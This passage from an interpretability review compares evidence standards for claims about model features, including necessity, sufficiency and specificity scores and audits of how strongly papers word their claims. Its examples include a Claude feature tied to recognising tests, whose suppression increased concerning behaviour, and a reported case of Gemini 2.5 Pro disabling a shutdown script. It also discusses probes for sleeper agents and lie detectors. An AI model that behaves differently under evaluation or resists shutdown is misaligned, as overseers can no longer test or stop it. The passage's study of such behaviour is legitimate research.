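The evidence for curve detectors does well by this standard. The photographs might have contained some other pattern that usually accompanies curves, but the drawings did not come from photographs, and the weights do not depend on any choice of test images. The drawings would not have excited the neurons if they had actually detected clocks, and if the neurons had also detected fur, the weights would probably have shown it. The tests are not completely independent, because the researchers used what they had learned from the weights to build the copy and used the neuron's inputs to reinterpret some of the hand labels.

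In the emotion studies, the 45 successful results from nine small models are much weaker evidence than 45 independent tests would be. Four of the nine models are further-trained versions of others in the group. If the texts used to derive the "desperate" direction had all described urgent situations, the direction could have represented urgency instead in every model. Deriving directions from pictures is more useful than adding a tenth model, because pictures are unlikely to share the texts' peculiarities.

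The 14 directions in the test-recognition study also provide less support than 14 independent directions would. The researchers chose some of the six additional features because they were active when the model said it was being tested, and others because their directions were similar to the differences between prompts, so we should expect them to have similar effects whatever they represent. In a second experiment, which used different scenarios and a different measure, another model held longer conversations with Claude and judged its conduct. Steering away from the "fake or suspicious content" feature again increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects in that experiment were much larger than those of random features.

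That is good additional evidence that the feature influences how Claude behaves. It adds little support for the label, because a feature that detects misconduct would probably have passed both experiments.

| | Curve detectors | Emotion directions in open models | Test recognition in Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Photographs, drawings and incoming weights agree | Effects on emotion predictions are selective, but overlap with sentiment remains | Example texts suggest fiction, fakery or suspicion |
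| Necessity | Not tested for classification | Removal impairs sentiment judgements in two small models | Steering away changes behaviour in some scenarios |
| Sufficiency | Not tested for classification | Steering changes tone and emotion predictions | Not tested, since the researchers only inhibited the directions |
| Main remaining rival | A rare second trigger | Pleasantness, emotion words or the situation | Noticing fiction or misconduct |

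## Matching the evidence to the claim: proposed standards

Steering Claude away from its "fake or suspicious content" feature changes the model's behaviour, but this doesn't show that the feature detects tests. In 2026, four groups proposed ways to distinguish such claims. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for each kind of claim, Barez and colleagues calculate scores, and Joshi and colleagues compare the wording of a claim with the method behind it. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes that researchers publish the assumptions behind their causal claims.

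### Grading the evidence for each claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies of SAEs and distinguished four claims that researchers make about a feature. The table gives their grades in shortened form.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits | Hand-picked examples that activate the feature | The description predicts activation on new examples, with and without the property | It also survives hard negatives and tells the feature apart from similar ones |
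| The feature predicts something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, compared with a baseline | Good predictions in other settings, against rivals with the same labelled data |
| The feature has a role in the computation | It is active alongside other features, or behaviour changes in an uncontrolled test | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other routes to the same output |
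| The feature can control a task | A few successful examples | Better results than a baseline, with side effects measured | Better results than equally well-tuned rivals, with lasting and robust effects |

A grade applies to one claim under stated conditions, so the same feature can have a different grade in each row. By this standard, the example texts for Claude's feature are weak evidence for its label. The steering experiment is moderate evidence that the feature has a role in Claude's behaviour, because steering random features had smaller effects.

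A good grade for control does not raise a component's grade for its role in the computation. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature can be useful for control even when the explanation of how it works is wrong. For example, a patch can change the output by activating a route that is normally dormant.

The grades also have no thresholds for the number of hard negatives or the size of an effect, so two reviewers could grade the same experiment differently.

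### Three scores for a causal role

Barez and colleagues propose measuring five things: whether a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour the components explain, how stable the findings are, whether the components have a causal role, and whether people can use the explanation. They define three scores for the causal role:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the component / normal performance)

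sufficiency = performance with only the component / normal performance

specificity = effect on the target / sum of the effects on the target and the control behaviours

The effects in the last formula are sizes, without plus or minus signs.

Suppose a network sorts reviews into positive and negative. Its accuracy is normally 0.90. It falls to 0.72 when researchers remove a component, and to 0.63 when they keep that component and replace all the others with reference values. Then

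necessity = 1 − 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.20

sufficiency = 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70

Removing the component lowers accuracy on the target task by 0.18. If it also lowers accuracy on two control tasks by 0.02 and 0.04, then

specificity = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02 + 0.04) = 0.75

The component seems largely sufficient and hardly necessary. But if half of the reviews are positive, the network could get 0.50 by guessing. Subtracting this from each accuracy gives

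corrected necessity = 1 − (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.45

corrected sufficiency = (0.63 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) ≈ 0.33

Now the component looks more necessary than sufficient. The original formulas could hardly have given that result, because they would have put necessity at only 0.44 even if removing the component had reduced the network to guessing, and sufficiency at 0.56 even if the component had done nothing.

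Chance is not always the right baseline. A network with most of its activations replaced may give the same answer to every review. If it always answers "positive" and 60% of the reviews are positive, its accuracy is 0.60 even though it detects nothing.

| Baseline subtracted | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The same three accuracies can therefore support very different conclusions. Researchers can find the right baseline by replacing every component and measuring the accuracy that remains. Barez and colleagues subtract such a baseline in another of their scores, which measures how well an SAE's reconstruction preserves a model's performance. They also recommend keeping or removing random sets of the same number of components. This would expose the problem, because a sufficiency of 0.70 is much less impressive if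 a random set scores 0.56.

The correction matters less when guessing rarely succeeds, as in a task with 1,000 classes. It is usually unnecessary if researchers measure the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers, because zero then means the model favors neither answer.

Specificity also needs a baseline. If a removal damaged all three tasks equally, specificity would be 0.33, so 0.75 is closer to an unspecific result than it seems. The score also depends on the number of controls. With ten more control tasks, each losing 0.02, specificity would fall from 0.75 to 0.41 for the same component. Because the formula uses only the sizes of the effects, not their direction, a component whose removal improved the target task by 0.18 would score the same as one whose removal worsened it by 0.18. Researchers could avoid most of these problems by choosing the controls before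 the experiment and reporting each effect separately.

All three scores are averages, and an average can hide a lot of variation between inputs. Barez and colleagues therefore also count the share of inputs on which an intervention has a meaningful effect, and measure whether the effect survives rewording:

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect across wordings / mean squared effect)

This is 1 if the effect is the same for every wording. As a rough illustration, we can apply the formula to the sentiment circuit that Li and colleagues amplified under four prompts. The gains, which ranged from 37.2 points down to 3.0, give a consistency of 0.57. (Barez and colleagues would calculate the score for each input separately and then average.)

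How high the scores should be is an open question, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold for success may be arbitrary. They also report that circuits, which are sets of connected components, typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Requiring scores near 1 would therefore rule out most published circuits. Researchers should also state how they tested sufficiency, because the formula above uses isolation while an appendix to the same survey uses patching.

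### What an average can hide

Some researchers go further and combine different kinds of evidence into a single number. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, does this for neurons in CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. Bocini chose ten highly selective neurons from a layer of 2,560 and gave each one four scores between 0 and 1:

- Selectivity: how well the neuron's activation separates images of its concept from other images.
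- Causal impact: how far CLIP's embedding, the list of 640 numbers that summarises an image, moves when researchers remove the neuron's activation or double it.
- Robustness: how little the neuron's average activation changes when researchers add noise to the images, shuffle parts of them or make small changes designed to mislead the network.
- Human consistency: how often people recognise the concept in images that strongly activate the neuron, including distorted and artificially generated ones.

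InterpScore is the average of the four. The table shows six of the ten neurons.

| Concept | Selectivity | Causal impact | Robustness | Human consistency | InterpScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
| Raised hand | 0.999 | 0.177 | 0.234 | 0.840 | 0.563 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.776 | 0.507 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.484 |
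| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.454 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |

High selectivity can make up for a weak causal role in this average. A perfectly selective neuron gets 0.25 from selectivity alone. If it also had perfect scores for robustness and human consistency, it would reach 0.75, higher than any of the ten neurons scored, even if it had no effect on CLIP's output.

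Among these ten, though, selectivity has almost no effect on the ranking because it hardly varies. Human consistency has more influence than causal impact, despite their equal weights, because its standard deviation across the neurons is about 0.26, compared with 0.07 for causal impact. It also has the most influence overall, and the six neurons with the highest human consistency have the six highest InterpScores. The mushroom neuron has the lowest causal impact but ranks sixth, two places above the fashion-model neuron, which has the highest.

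Even the thesis's own summary of these results wrongly describes the Arabic neuron as having "zero causality", when the neuron's causal score is the fourth highest.

#### How far an embedding moves, and in which direction

The causal score itself doesn't show whether a neuron's influence has anything to do with its concept. Bocini calculates it from

shift = length of the change in the embedding / length of the original embedding

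causal impact = 1 − exp(−average shift)

where the average covers both removing and doubling the activation. By this formula, the fashion-model neuron's score corresponds to an average shift of about 37%, and the mushroom neuron's to about 9%.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4), with a length of 5. If removing a neuron changed it to (3.6, 4.8), the change would have a length of 1 and the shift would be 0.2. But CLIP matches images to captions by the direction of the embedding and ignores its length. The new embedding points the same way as the old one, so it would match every caption as well as before. Another change with a length of 1 might make CLIP mistake a mushroom for an umbrella, and the causal score would be the same.

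A large shift therefore shows that the neuron influences the embedding, but not that it contributes information about mushrooms. To test whether it does, researchers could measure how removing the neuron changes the match between mushroom pictures and the caption "a mushroom", and compare this with the change for other captions. They should also repeat the test on pictures of other things.

Bocini finds that the average of the other three scores predicts human consistency better than selectivity alone. That is easy when selectivity is nearly constant. The rank correlation was 0.33 in a sample of ten neurons, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time.

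Bocini recommends publishing the four scores alongside their average, which solves much of the problem. Barez and colleagues also want researchers to report all five of their dimensions. If a claim requires a neuron to be both selective and influential, the weaker of those two scores is a better guide than their average.

### Claims worded more strongly than the experiment

A paper with good measurements can still make a misleading claim in its abstract. Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens, using 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They classified each claim by Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactual, once for its method and once for its wording.

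Probing counted as association, while ablation, patching and steering counted as intervention. Phrases such as "correlates with" belonged to the lowest level, and "mediates" belonged to the middle one. The highest level included "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit", because readers may think these words mean the researchers have found the unique mechanism.

In 53.5% of the claims, the wording was at a higher level than the method. The gap was usually one level, as when researchers patched some components and then called them "the circuit". In 12.4% of the claims it was two levels, as when researchers described a probe's success as "the model encodes" a concept. Gaps were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so the need to be brief in an abstract doesn't explain them.

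These percentages are uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original classifications with some human oversight. When seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, repeated the work, they all agreed on the level of the wording for only 34.4% of claims. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of overstated claims fell from 53.5% to 41.9% when it used a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues also tested the effect of treating 12 doubtful cases as harmless conventions, which lowered the original 53.5% to 47.0%. They conclude that the true rate is between 47% and 54%, but the 41.9% from their own repeat falls outside that range. A safer conclusion would be that strong wording is common. Joshi and colleagues also stress that they measured how readers could misunderstand a claim, not whether the finding behind it was wrong.

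The word "encodes" shows how hard it is to fix the problem with vocabulary alone. The audit's instructions place "encodes" at the highest level, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of mere association. Someone who trains an accurate probe and writes that a layer "encodes sentiment" would satisfy the checklist but, by the audit's standard, overstate the finding by two levels.

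The rest of the checklist is more useful because it requires researchers to state the quantity they measured, the explanations they haven't ruled out, the conditions they varied and the limits of the claim. For example, a result might apply to English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, but not to other languages or larger models.

We also shouldn't require a component to meet the three levels in order. Intervention is stronger evidence than association for a causal claim, but it doesn't establish selectivity. For example, the feature that made a model write about war was active mainly on sentences about business competition.

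### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

An identification assumption is a condition that must be true for a measured effect to support a causal claim. For example, researchers who base a causal claim on patching normally assume that the patch did not activate an otherwise inactive pathway.

Lin and Liu argue that researchers often report a high score, which shows what changed in the experiment, when they should defend the assumption that makes this change evidence for one mechanism and not another. They take their remedy from econometrics. When economists claim that one thing caused another, they state the conditions under which their data would show this, so that critics know what to attack.

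Their proposal has five requirements:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. If it does, name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a separate section, with reasons to believe each one.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain what would remain of the conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

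Suppose researchers cite patching as evidence that a model uses a certain direction to judge sentiment. They could state that they assume there is no dormant route, and test this assumption, for instance by patching the whole layer. If the assumption failed, they could still claim that patching the direction changes the model's judgement, but not that the model normally uses the direction.

Researchers who interpret SAE features often assume that the features are the model's basic units. Lin and Liu cite a test by Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. About a third of the larger SAE's features were missing from the smaller one. Lin and Liu point out that earlier papers had relied on the assumption without stating it, so readers had no warning of what would follow if it was false.

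#### The audits

Lin and Liu first examined ten papers deliberately selected from several areas of interpretability. None had a separate section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. None included a full test that could have falsified an assumption, and three included a partial one. Five used a score to support a causal claim without separately defending the assumptions, and three more did so in part.

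The remaining two papers separated the score from the assumptions. Both examined how a popular kind of test can fail, and one was the study in which Makelov and colleagues found misleading patching directions. In this small sample, the only researchers who separated the score from the assumptions were those studying the difference between them.

In a second audit, two people independently judged whether each of 30 papers used a score in place of an argument about assumptions. Lin and Liu counted 19 that did when they settled disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 when they settled them against the papers. The two judges agreed on 77% of the papers. Their kappa was 0.43, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

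The larger audit also found no separate section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers, and Lin and Liu call this result robust. But the two people read only the titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could not have found such a section even if it existed. The larger audit therefore adds almost nothing on this point to the result from the first ten papers. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they didn't check the full texts and that neither sample shows how common the problem is in the whole field.

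A separate section is also an imperfect sign of good practice. Researchers might test an assumption carefully in the middle of their results, or list five assumptions in a separate section and test none. Lin and Liu recognise that their requirements could become a formality and want reviewers to check for real tests. Their fourth requirement is the most valuable for this reason, because without it readers would mainly learn from the list what the researchers had failed to check.

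### When success on the task is enough

Researchers who want a method that works may not need to make a claim about detection. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for judging research by proxy tasks instead. These are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can yet test directly, such as catching a future model that secretly pursues its own aims.

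They came to this view partly through their work on SAEs. For much of 2024, they measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations from a few features, but they found it hard to say what a better score meant. They learned more by testing SAEs on specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE features would work better on new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. Nanda adds in a talk that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. When the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or manipulate, linear probes and steering vectors did better.

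For monitoring and control, success on the task is often the right standard. A company that uses a probe to catch sleeper agents needs to know how many the probe catches and how often it raises a false alarm in ordinary use. A probe that detects only a harmless by-product of the behaviour is good enough, as long as the two keep occurring together.

Sometimes researchers can answer their question without looking at any component. In an example from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

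Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task may not carry over to new conditions. Such success supports a broader conclusion only if researchers can rule out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They point to edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, and to probes that fail on new kinds of data.

The pragmatic researchers themselves give an example of this danger. A lie detector might respond only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". If 95% of the lies in a benchmark contain such an admission but only 10% of the lies in real use do, the detector will catch 95% of lies on the benchmark and 10% in real use. Their answer is to keep looking for ways a proxy could mislead them, test on different data and replace the proxy when it no longer tracks the goal.

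The two sides therefore agree about the danger but propose different remedies. When researchers can test the detector under the new conditions, the pragmatic remedy seems better, because a fresh test is more informative than a theory of how the detector works. Researchers cannot run such a test on a future model or a kind of deception that nobody has yet observed. In those cases, knowing that the detector responds to admissions would be very useful, because researchers could predict which lies it will miss.

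Still, a good explanation of a mechanism doesn't guarantee that a method will work elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues mention circuits that also proved brittle on new kinds of input. The mathematical guarantees they recommend depend on assumptions about the data, and those assumptions can fail in new conditions. Evidence about the mechanism can help researchers choose what to test next, but they still need to run the test.

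### Which claim needs which evidence

The table below is this report's own synthesis of the four proposals and the experiments in the earlier sections. It lists the minimum evidence needed for each claim. Each claim is about a stated network, behaviour and range of inputs.

The claims do not form a single scale, because a component can induce a behaviour without responding to the concept. "Can induce" therefore does not require the evidence for "responds to". "Is used for" does require it, because here it means that the network uses the component's information about the concept. Showing that the network performs worse without the component is not enough to support that claim, since the network may need the component only for its general functioning. If researchers see an effect only when they also change the component's likely substitutes, the claim applies to the group.

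The claim that a component "is the detector of" a concept needs the most evidence because "the" implies that there is only one. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers often use "the" simply to refer to whatever they found. Writing "a detector" would avoid the misunderstanding and require much less evidence.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The component **responds to** the concept | High precision on the natural mix of inputs and a stated recall, measured on new examples that include hard negatives and weak activations | The strongest examples, or high accuracy on a balanced test |
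| The network **uses** the component **for** a behaviour | The evidence for "responds to". Replacing its activation with values from other real inputs also changes the behaviour as predicted, more than matched random changes do and with little effect on control behaviours. For a direction, checks for a dormant route | An accurate probe, or damage after setting the component to zero |
| The component **can induce** a behaviour | Activating or transplanting it produces the behaviour on new inputs more often than matched random interventions do, with the strength, prompts and side effects reported | A few striking outputs, or a change in the component's own activation |
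| The component **is the detector of** the concept | The evidence for "responds to" and "is used for", tests against rival labels, and a search that finds no other component doing the same job | Evidence for "responds to" and "is used for" alone, which supports "a detector" |
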